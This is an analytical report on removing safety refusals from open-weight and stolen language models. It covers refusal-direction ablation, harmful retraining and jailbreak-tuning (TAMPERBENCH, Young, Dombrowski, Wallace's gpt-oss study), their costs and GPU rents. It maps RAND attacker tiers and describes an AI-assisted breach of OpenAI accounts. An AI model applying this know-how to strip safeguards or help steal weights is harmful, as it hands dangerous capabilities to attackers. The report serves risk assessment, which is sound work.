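Success varied a good deal between models. On 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models had attack success rates of 78% to 84% with their default system prompts. The edited Llama 2 models had rates of 23%, 7% and 4% with the default prompt, from the smallest model to the largest. Without it, the rates rose to 80%, 61% and 63%. A thief can leave the prompt out, so the higher rates better reflect what he could achieve. More than a third of the requests to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model still failed, whereas Lermen and colleagues had reduced the same model's refusals to almost nothing by retraining. The two teams used different requests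 and measures, but the large gap suggests that the more expensive method worked more thoroughly on this model.

Later research reports more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes many directions that can each control refusal. They form cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorts refusals into 11 groups and finds a different direction for each. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble, for instance, a model's admission that it lacks some ability.

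Which of the 11 directions a holder uses makes little difference, because pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. But removing one direction left other components of refusal in place, so an edit aimed at a single direction can be incomplete.

A model may also still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal but leave the representation of harm intact. The holder only wants to remove refusals, so he can leave that representation in place.

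If newer safety training spread refusals more widely through the model, then removing them by editing the weights directly, commonly nicknamed "abliteration", should have become harder. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this by comparing an older and a newer release in five pairs of open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion weights. An automatic judge scored the edited models on 972 harmful requests. After edits based on refusal directions, the newer releases kept anywhere from 1 percentage point less refusal to 37 points more than the older ones.

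Most of those differences are hard to separate from chance. Only the increase in the OLMo family clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. The increase in Gemma came from a set of requests for malicious code, and it reversed on the public test sets. One edit made the newest Gemma model refuse more than before. A newer method that optimises the edit without looking for a direction produced results from 26 points less refusal to 34 points more, though each result comes from a single run.

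Young allowed every method the same 100 search trials and limited how far an edit could change the model's output. The results therefore measure how much refusal remains after a modest effort, but not how much would remain if someone kept trying, changed methods or retrained the model. They suggest that for a holder of a newer model, the cheapest method may fail and he may have to pay for another.

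### The widest current test

TAMPERBENCH is the broadest recent comparison of how well refusals survive tampering. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to eight billion weights. The models included both base and post-trained models, and five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

The nine attacks covered most of the ways a holder might weaken a safeguard. Six retrained the model on harmful material, and two retrained it on harmless material to imitate accidental damage. The ninth altered the model's internal representations while it was running. The team ran 40 trials with different training settings for each combination of model and attack, or about 7,560 in all.

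A model that has lost most of its abilities can still seem to comply with everything, so a search like this would tend to select ruined models unless it limited the loss of ability. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted a result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. A model that began at 50%, for example, had to score at least 45%. When a model failed this condition, its scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, maths and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

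All 21 models, including the five with extra defences, failed against at least one attack. Worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights.

The most effective attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines retraining with the kind of prompt people use to get around refusals. It gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. The other attacks that retrained on harmful material averaged between 0.76 and 0.82. The attack on internal representations had comparatively mild effects on the larger models.

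A holder would not need to find the best attack. For the undefended seven- and eight-billion-parameter models, the average across all the malicious attacks was 0.82 to 0.85, only a little below the result for the best attack. Hossain and colleagues treat this average as a rough guide to how much an attacker would need to search. By that measure, a holder could choose almost any published method and expect to do nearly as well, provided he searched for good settings. An automated search also replaces some of the skill needed to choose those settings by hand.

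The post-trained Mistral model already scored 0.64 for harmfulness before anyone altered it, so tampering accounts for only part of the 0.90 it reached after an attack. That attack had less safety training to undo than one that brought a Llama model to the same score.

The main experiments stop at eight billion weights, but preliminary runs covered two larger models, with 64 harmful examples and 30 trials per attack. Harmful retraining with an adapter took the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the eight-billion version. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its smaller version. Jailbreak-tuning took the larger Qwen3 to 0.88, nearly the same as the smaller one. Two models are a small sample, but refusals showed no sign of becoming harder to remove as models grow to this size.

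Hossain and colleagues give no prices. If each run on the 70-billion-parameter model had cost $2.50, Volkov's ceiling, 30 runs would have cost $75. Searching for good settings multiplies the cost of removal, but a single run costs very little.

### What the altered model loses

The published losses of capability are mostly small, but they depend on how the holder removes the refusals and on how hard he pushes.

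Qwen3-8B in TAMPERBENCH is the clearest example of how removing refusals can damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues lifted the 10% limit and selected only for harmfulness, retraining all of the model's weights cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The model complied with dangerous requests but had lost most of its ability to answer hard questions. A careful holder can avoid this by testing the model and discarding the failures, as the researchers did, but a careless one may see that the refusals are gone and not notice the damage.

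Multiple-choice scores can also hold steady while a model's written answers get worse. Dombrowski and colleagues found that retraining left the Llama 3 models' scores on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology almost unchanged, at around 55% for the smallest model and up to 85% for the largest. But another model rated their written answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower than before retraining. The drop was smaller in larger models. Refusal-direction ablation caused almost no such drop in the models on which the team could use it.

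Volkov's results are similar. Scores fell most on multi-step school maths problems. An adapter lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score from 92% to 87%, while ablation left it at 92%. The eight-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76% to 68% with an adapter and to 71% with ablation. Other scores rose or fell by a few points, and some of those changes may be noise because the tests were shortened.

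Ablation therefore seems to harm a model's capabilities less than retraining does, though it sometimes leaves more refusals behind. The methods Young compared use a quick check on the first word fragment of each reply to limit the harm, but passing that check did not reliably prevent a loss of capability.

Removing refusals does not make a model good at the tasks it used to refuse. Young cites an experiment in which this kind of edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Dombrowski and colleagues account for this by multiplying a model's rate of compliance by its score on a test of dangerous knowledge. A model that complies with 5% of requests and scores 85% on the test gets 0.05 × 0.85, or about 0.04. If its compliance rises to 95% and its test score stays the same, it gets 0.81. A small model that scores 55%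 on the test would get only 0.52 at the same rate of compliance. On this measure, safety training holds back more dangerous knowledge in a larger model, so the holder gains more by removing it.

Most of these tests use short questions, but a thief may want the model for long tasks. A model that completes each step correctly 99% of the time would finish 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. At 98% per step, the figure is about 13%. A loss of accuracy too small to show up on a short test could therefore matter a great deal in a long cyberattack. This calculation probably overstates the effect, because it assumes that the model never repairs its mistakes, and capable models often do.

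### Prices for the largest models

There are few published figures for the cost of removing refusals from models with more than 100 billion weights. Studies of models that large show that refusals can be removed, but the cost has to be estimated.

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with them. As one part of this work, they trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with slight changes to the training settings, the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

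The same study describes a hypothetical attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget, but that budget also covers training the model to be better at biology and hacking. The team gives no separate price for removing refusals. It also used OpenAI's own training system on OpenAI's own model, so an outsider's costs might have been different.

Dombrowski and colleagues retrained a larger model with less equipment. They used eight H100s to retrain the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on 51 examples. They don't report the time or the price. At $2 an hour per GPU, eight would cost $16 an hour, so even a full week would cost $2,688.

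That experiment did need extra skill. The team's usual software could not alter a model of this size on the hardware available, so the researchers wrote a separate program to retrain a compressed copy. They could not apply refusal-direction ablation to that copy. Ablation was the cheapest method for small models, but at this scale it may be unavailable until someone does the engineering needed to support it.

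Prices for frontier-sized models are extrapolated from smaller ones. If the cost of retraining rises in proportion to size, retraining a stolen model with two trillion weights would cost about 29 times as much as retraining one with 70 billion.

| Starting price for 70 billion weights | One run at two trillion weights | Forty runs |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (Llama 3, 2024) | About $70 | About $2,900 |
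| $200 (Llama 2-Chat, 2023) | About $5,700 | About $230,000 |

The bottom row is probably far too high, because it applies the 2023 ceiling to every run even though software has improved since then. The top row could be too low. A model of this size has to be split across many GPUs, which spend part of their time exchanging data, and a model trained to reason at length may need longer examples. But many large models use only part of their weights for each word fragment, so each example would take less computation than the calculation assumes.

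It is also uncertain whether a frontier model's refusals could be removed as easily. Developers have changed their safety training since Llama 3, and closed models may have had more of it. But among open models, how easily refusals can be removed does not seem to depend on size. Young cites a comparison of 24 open models in which the type of safety training and the model's architecture best predicted how well direct editing worked.

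Hardware adds little to the difficulty of removing refusals. With compressed weights, Lermen and colleagues needed about 70 to 80 gigabytes of memory to train their adapter, roughly the same as to run the model. Someone who can run a stolen frontier model would therefore have much of the hardware needed to retrain it, and would mainly lack the training examples, the software and a person who knows how to use them.

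## What else does a holder need before a stolen model is useful?

A holder needs computing power to run the model, knowledge of its architecture, and a model that is good at the work he wants from it. In 2024, RAND listed the first two as prerequisites for abusing stolen weights and thought an attacker could meet both, though models and rents have changed since then. Renting machines to run a stolen model with one trillion weights would cost about as much every 50 minutes as one attempt at removing its refusals.

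### Renting the machines

A language model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of the processors running it, usually GPUs. One trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding those weights takes eight of them, the number in a standard server.

That leaves 128 gigabytes of working memory. The model stores intermediate results for every word fragment it reads or writes, so it needs more of this memory for long jobs, and more still for several jobs at once. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights at one byte each. *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a setup guide from vLLM, a software project for running language models, recommends at least 16 H800s for jobs of about 128,000 word fragments. The H800 is an older GPU with less memory. The guide also lists 16 H200s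 as a tested setup.

Compressing the weights reduces the number of machines needed to run a model. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a Bulgarian supercomputer, lists a later Kimi model at about 2 terabytes with two bytes per weight and 594 gigabytes with roughly half a byte. NVIDIA has tested compressed versions on eight H200 GPUs and on four newer B200s.

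The cloud company Nebius raised its price for an H200 to $5.40 an hour in October 2026, according to a customer notice described in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported a B200 price of $9.52 an hour in late November. The table applies these prices to a model with one trillion weights.

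| Machines | Suitable for | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 B200s | A compressed copy | $38 | $27,400 |
| 8 H200s | A compressed copy, or one byte per weight with little working memory | $43 | $31,100 |
| 16 H200s | One byte per weight and long jobs | $86 | $62,200 |

Removing refusals from a model this size would cost about $36 per attempt, or about $1,430 for 40 attempts, based on scaling up Volkov's 2024 price for a model with 70 billion weights. Renting eight H200s would cost $36 for 50 minutes and $1,430 for 33 hours. Removal would cost more than a month's rent for those H200s only at the much higher 2023 ceiling, which gives about $114,000 for 40 attempts and is probably far too high.

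Changes in rent since 2024 don't alter this comparison much. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the average rent of an H100, the GPU used in many of the removal experiments, as $4.77 an hour in the second quarter of 2024 and $2.80 in March 2026. By mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 on one measure, while the typical advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). These measures differ by almost 30%, so the rents in the table are also rough.

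Removing the safety training can cost more than running the model for a holder who wants only a few answers. Five hours on eight H200s costs $216, much less than 40 attempts at removal. Such a holder might make only one attempt and accept some remaining refusals. Removal is a small part of the total cost for someone who plans to use the model every day for months.

RAND estimated that running a model cost less than $0.005 per thousand word fragments. That is realistic for a busy service, but a lone holder also pays for idle capacity. NVIDIA's tested setups produce about 50 word fragments a second for each user, or 180,000 an hour. At that speed, a single user on four B200s would pay about $0.21 per thousand. He would need to run about 42 jobs at once to get down to RAND's figure, if the machines could handle that many without slowing down. A lone user would probably get faster output, so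 his real cost should be somewhat below $0.21.

He may also have trouble finding machines to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out in early 2026. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none, and some large providers had stopped renting out single servers. An ordinary customer can wait or sign a one-year contract, but someone with stolen weights may not want to give a provider his name or keep the weights on its machines for a year.

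A holder who owns enough computers avoids the cost of renting them and the risk of exposure that comes with renting, and can also use them to remove the model's refusals. Computing power is therefore a minor obstacle for an organisation that already has a suitable cluster, but a larger one for someone who has to rent.

### Knowing how to run the file

A file of weights does not include the program that runs the model. The holder also needs to know the order of the calculations, how the model divides text into fragments and, in many large models, the rule that determines which part of the model processes each fragment. If any of these is wrong, the output may be nonsense.

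RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights. A description of it is tiny compared with terabytes of weights, many more employees need to know it, and an engineer could memorize it. An attacker might also be able to infer it from the weights. For example, the matrix dimensions show how wide the model is, and the number of repeated groups of matrices shows how many layers it has.

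*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the design knowledge behind AI models. It describes this knowledge as scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The experts consulted for the report thought even the least capable attackers had a good chance of getting it through people, for instance from an employee who talks too freely. The report also notes that the weights themselves can reveal some of the innovations behind a model.

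Anyone who can steal frontier weights could probably also learn the model's architecture. If the thief took the weights from the machines that serve customers, the program that runs the model may have been there too.

Someone who receives only the weights may find the model harder to run. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, a large model with several new design features and about 1.56 terabytes of weights, AMD published a tested setup that day for running it on eight of its MI355X accelerators. A stolen model with an unpublished design would come with no such setup, so the first recipients would have to write the software to run it or get that software from the thief. Later recipients could use whatever the first ones posted.

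This work takes engineers' time more than money, and safety training doesn't add to it. It could well take more labour than removing refusals, for which published methods already exist.

### What removing refusals exposes

Once the model runs and complies, the holder gets whatever dangerous knowledge the model already had. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate usable dangerous knowledge by multiplying compliance by test score. They call the increase in this estimate after someone removes the safeguards the "safety gap".

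The team measured compliance and knowledge separately. For compliance, it used 1,111 requests about biological, chemical and computer attacks, written by another language model. For knowledge, it used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related subjects, most of them harmless in themselves. It counted whichever of the four options the model rated most likely, even if the model would have refused to answer, so safety training could not hide what the model knew. A more natural test would be to ask a model realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers, but the team knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself help an attacker.

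The main results cover biology and five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Before tampering, most of the models scored below 0.05 for usable dangerous knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of size. Larger models knew more but also refused more reliably, and these effects roughly cancelled out. After the team removed the safeguards, usable dangerous knowledge rose with model size. Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

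A developer who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger between the smallest Llama model and one 400 times its size. Such tests don't measure how much a thief gains by removing refusals.

The 70-billion-weight model, Llama 3.3, was an exception. Before anyone altered it, it complied with many more dangerous requests than the other models did, so removing its safety training added less to what a user could already get by asking.

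The measure probably understates how much the gap grows with size, because it doesn't correct for guessing. Random guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right, so a model with no relevant knowledge would score 0.25 on the measure if it complied with every request. Correcting for guessing lowers the smallest Llama model's score from 55% to about 40%, and the largest's from 85% to about 80%. The largest model's score is then twice the smallest's, rather than about one and a half times.

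Multiplying the compliance rate by the accuracy rate also assumes that a model is as likely to comply on subjects where it is accurate as on those where it isn't. This assumption matters little once the model rarely refuses. If a model complies with 95% of requests and is able to answer 85% of them correctly, it will give correct answers to between 80% and 85% of them, and the product, 81%, is in that range.

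More seriously, a model that picks the right option may still be unable to help with an attack. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones they used, in which case their measure is too high. Their shorter account of the work, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), adds that the small data sets may not reveal everything a model can do, which would make the measure too low. They also studied only two families of models, and none of the models had been trained to resist tampering.

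### Knowledge and skill the model may lack

Removing refusals does not give a model knowledge it never learned or the ability to finish a long job. Wallace and colleagues tested the limits of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by training it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who could improve an existing model but could not have built one this good from scratch. A thief may be in much the same position, since theft gives him a model he could not have built.

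After removing the refusals, the team trained one version to be better at biology, using a web browser, and another to be better at hacking contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs. They compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and also compared the biology version with other open-weight models.

In biology, much of the improvement came from ending the refusals and adding the browser. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero only because it refused them all, and the altered model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. But the altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lost on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit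 that studies biological risks, the two models were about equal.

On hacking tasks, removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused them. The additional training helped slightly at most. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps, every version scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The models misjudged how long commands would take, had trouble with their tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level contest problem to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

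OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach the company's High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)). In biology, High means a model can meaningfully help novices create a known threat. So by OpenAI's standard, someone could remove every refusal from this model, spend far more on improving it, and still not have a highly dangerous model.

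The company was judging its own product shortly before releasing it, so its findings warrant some caution. Wallace and colleagues also admit that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. They did not give the competing open-weight models the same dangerous training, which makes gpt-oss look stronger by comparison.

The finding applies poorly to stolen frontier models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was already treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Someone who stole the best closed weights would have started with more capability than the team could train into gpt-oss. By September 2026 the company had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so it is no longer safe to assume that a stolen model would be held back by the clumsiness that limited gpt-oss in 2025.

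### What the person using it has to do

A model can give correct instructions to someone who can't carry them out. In biology, the user also needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, none of which comes with the weights. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help with this kind of work.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

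Four people in the AI group managed it (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). That difference could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Its members got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, even when they did not finish.

Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, a hindrance, to 2.62 times. They had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a participant's odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help, but better evidence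 that they did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

One reason for the failures was that models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells and careful handling look like.

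The companies' safety classifiers were switched off during the trial, as they would be for a stolen copy. But the commercial models presumably kept their trained refusals, so the trial did not measure the effect of removing them. It also did not compare 2025 models with later ones. A model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences might have helped more with the task that most participants failed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

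The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did each task separately. A novice with a stolen model would have to get the laboratory and materials himself and combine the tasks into one project. A trained biologist would be better able to spot wrong answers, ask good questions and do the lab work. He may lose more useful help to refusals than a novice would, but he is also more likely to manage without the model.

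Hacking doesn't require anything like a laboratory, and OpenAI says Astra can do much of the work itself. Someone who stole a model like that for cyberattacks would still need machines to run it, targets and a way to avoid being caught, but might need little hacking skill.

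## How do removal costs compare with what each kind of attacker can spend?

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. A hobbyist hacker in the lowest of RAND's five tiers of attackers can spend up to $1,000 on a whole operation, so removal could take a fifth of that budget. A leading state-sponsored group can spend up to $10 million on an ordinary operation, and $200 is 0.002% of that.

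These percentages need several corrections, because frontier models are much larger and RAND drew up its tiers to rank break-ins. The corrections matter for attackers with the smallest budgets, but hardly any correction could change whether those with the largest budgets can afford removal.

### RAND's tiers of attackers

RAND ranks attacks by operational capacity (OC), which combines the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. The table condenses the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted in 2026. Each budget is a maximum.

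| Tier | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists; also insiders |
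| OC4 | 100 people from several fields, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, help from a state | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State access built up over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The tiers describe operations, and one organisation can run operations in several tiers. A capable criminal group might spend months on robbing one company (OC3) while making low-effort attempts on many others (OC2). The most advanced states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. RAND treats the tiers as points on a continuous range, and each tier includes all the capabilities of those below it.

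RAND puts disgruntled employees in OC3 with crime syndicates because protecting the weights from either takes about the same investment. An employee acting alone has far less money and hacking skill than the ten professionals in RAND's description of that tier, but already has access to sensitive systems.

### The matching security levels

For each tier of attacker, RAND defines a security level (SL) that should stop it. To set the levels, RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each of its 38 attack methods was for each tier, from 1 to 5. It generally placed the defences against a method in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

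| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Multifactor authentication, fairly frequent software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most of OC2 | Weights stored only on servers and never on staff computers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3, including insiders | Tightly controlled access through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
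| SL4 | Most of OC4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of OC5 | Storage with no connection to the outside world except for production use, eight independent layers |

Eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals may therefore have no defence against some methods that states use.

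The experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

A security level describes the odds against a single operation, but attackers can try again. If an attack has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success. States that can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year can make several attempts on the same developer.

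### Removal cost as a share of the budget

The table compares each tier's budget with three removal costs: the 2023 ceiling of $200, the $2,900 estimated for 40 attempts on a model with two trillion weights, and a hypothetical $20,000 for a very large model that is harder to retrain than expected from smaller ones.

| Tier | Budget | At $200 | At $2,900 | At $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 20% | 2.9 times the budget | 20 times the budget |
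| OC2 | $10,000 | 2% | 29% | Twice the budget |
| OC3 | $1 million | 0.02% | 0.29% | 2% |
| OC4 | $10 million | 0.002% | 0.029% | 0.2% |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 0.00002% | 0.00029% | 0.002% |

Raising the price of removal from $200 to $20,000 puts it out of reach of a lone attacker, amateur or professional, but makes little difference to anyone else. The dividing line falls between OC2 and OC3, where an attacker's budget grows a hundredfold.

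Suppose attackers start to hesitate when removal would take a tenth of their budget, an arbitrary threshold. Removal would then have to cost $1,000 to deter OC2, $100,000 for OC3, $1 million for OC4 and $100 million for OC5. Even the improbably high estimate of $230,000 for 40 attempts is below the thresholds for OC4 and OC5. The OC5 threshold is more than OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4, so removing a safeguard that expensive would cost some attackers more than training a model of that class themselves.

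Removing safety training also takes a smaller share of labour from better-resourced attackers. Suppose one engineer needs ten working days to prepare the examples, get the software running and check the altered model. An OC1 operation lasts several days, so it would end before the engineer finished. An OC2 attacker with four weeks would need half that time. An OC3 group of ten people working for four months has about 800 working days, so the removal would take a little over 1% of its labour. For an OC4 operation, the share would be about 0.04%. All of them would still have to wait two weeks, unless extra people could speed up the work.

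### What the budgets leave out

RAND's budgets cover only the theft, not any later use of the model. An attacker who spends the whole budget on getting the weights may have nothing left for retraining them, but an organisation that pays $10 million for a theft presumably has money set aside for using what it steals.

Running the model also costs money. Renting eight H200 GPUs costs about $31,100 a month, so the whole OC2 budget would cover less than ten days and the OC1 budget about 23 hours. Attackers who would find removal a serious expense would therefore struggle to keep the model running anyway, unless they had free access to machines or needed the model only briefly.

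For states, the budgets overstate what an operation costs. RAND gives the example of a Chrome browser exploit that lets an attacker run his own code, which might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the exploit can reuse it in several operations and pay much less for each one after the first, which leaves more money for everything else.

It is also unclear whether RAND's budgets include wages. If they do, pay may take up most of an OC4 operation's $10 million, which comes to $100,000 per person for the year. But even if only 1% of the budget were left after wages, the remaining $100,000 would be enough to remove the refusals five times at the hypothetical cost of $20,000.

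RAND's scale classifies attackers, so it doesn't cover people who download a leaked copy. Some of them may have no more than the $1,000 budget of an OC1 attacker, but they have spent none of it on stealing the weights.

### The skill needed to remove refusals

RAND's tiers rank attackers by their skill at stealing weights. Someone who is very good at finding software flaws or recruiting employees may never have trained a model. RAND's definition of OC4 mentions experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations, but not in machine learning.

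Skill at removing refusals therefore needs a second scale. The experiments on open-weight models suggest the rough one below, ordered from the least to the most demanding task.

| What the holder does | Skill required | Evidence | Tiers likely to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a copy that someone else has already stripped | Getting a large model to run | No removal work is left to do | OC1 and above, given suitable machines |
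| Applies a published method to a model that existing software can handle | Some programming and experience of training models | Volkov altered a small model in half an hour on a free cloud service, and Hossain and colleagues chose settings by automated search | Some of OC1 and OC2, most of OC3 |
| Adapts a method to a model that existing software can't handle | Professional machine-learning engineering | Dombrowski and colleagues wrote their own program to retrain a model with 405 billion weights | OC3 groups that recruit an engineer, most of OC4 and OC5 |
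| Removes refusals and adds new abilities through large-scale training | A team with experience close to that of a frontier developer | OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b on its own training system | OC4 and OC5 operations that can call on a strong AI developer |

The last column is a judgement. AI researchers ran these experiments, so the results show what specialists can do, but we can infer little from them about how well a hacker would do on a first attempt.

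The first holder of a stolen frontier model with an unpublished design would probably have to adapt a removal method himself. A lone professional might be able to raise $2,900 and still not know how to do this. He could hire someone or pass the weights on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks the resources to use stolen design knowledge might sell it to someone who has them. The same is true of weights, and the buyer's skill would then matter more than the thief's.

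Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also write that a stolen weight file gives an attacker "immediate, deployable capability", which the attacker can run and retrain without further research. This is about right for an organisation with a computing cluster and engineers who can use it, but it overstates what one person with a few thousand dollars could do.

A state's ability to do the most demanding removal work depends more on its AI industry than on its hackers, so a state with skilled hackers but no strong AI industry could still find the work difficult. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier and says that state policy and capital support their distribution. The people who build such models can presumably retrain a stolen one, though an intelligence service would still need their help. The committee also attributes much of China's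 apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If so, that progress is weaker evidence that Chinese developers can invent new methods, but still good evidence that they can train large models.

### Which tiers could steal frontier weights?

The figures for a tier of attackers matter only if those attackers can get the weights. Developers' voluntary safety policies often define their levels by the attackers that a model should be safe from, but RAND found in 2024 that these policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, describe companies' approaches to security as inconsistent and expect them to remain uneven if the industry regulates itself. A developer's stated level is therefore better evidence of its goal than of which attackers it can stop.

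Companies' actions can be more informative. Anthropic delayed training its next model, partly for security, which suggests that it saw room for improvement.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, judging from outside the companies, think most frontier developers may already have taken the measures in the lower security levels, and that developers can probably begin on the third level now. They expect the fourth and fifth to change how a company works and perhaps to require government help. Their estimate is about protecting design knowledge, but their levels build on RAND's levels for weights, so it should apply roughly to weights too.

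If they are right, OC4 and OC5 operations could plausibly steal weights from any leading developer. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not feasibly protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. OC3 attackers could plausibly succeed against a developer that has not completed SL3. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

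To steal weights, OC1 and OC2 attackers would mostly need the developer to make a mistake. Such mistakes happen, and experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several kinds of attack as feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords and badly configured systems. But an attacker who gets in with an exposed password must still copy terabytes of weights without anyone noticing, which is much harder.

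AI models may be making intrusion cheaper than RAND assumed in 2024. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron used Claude models to get into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some OpenAI users, including employees, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They were looking for flaws to report to OpenAI for a reward. Claude Opus 4.8 helped the team find flaws in the software behind OpenAI's community forum but could not exploit them. Anthropic released Opus 5 that night, and the team gained access the next day.

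The operation took less than three days. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers, told CBS News that it would have taken him two to three months alone and without Claude. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) reports that using the models cost under $3,000. That is within the OC2 budget, and three people for three days is less labour than one person for several weeks.

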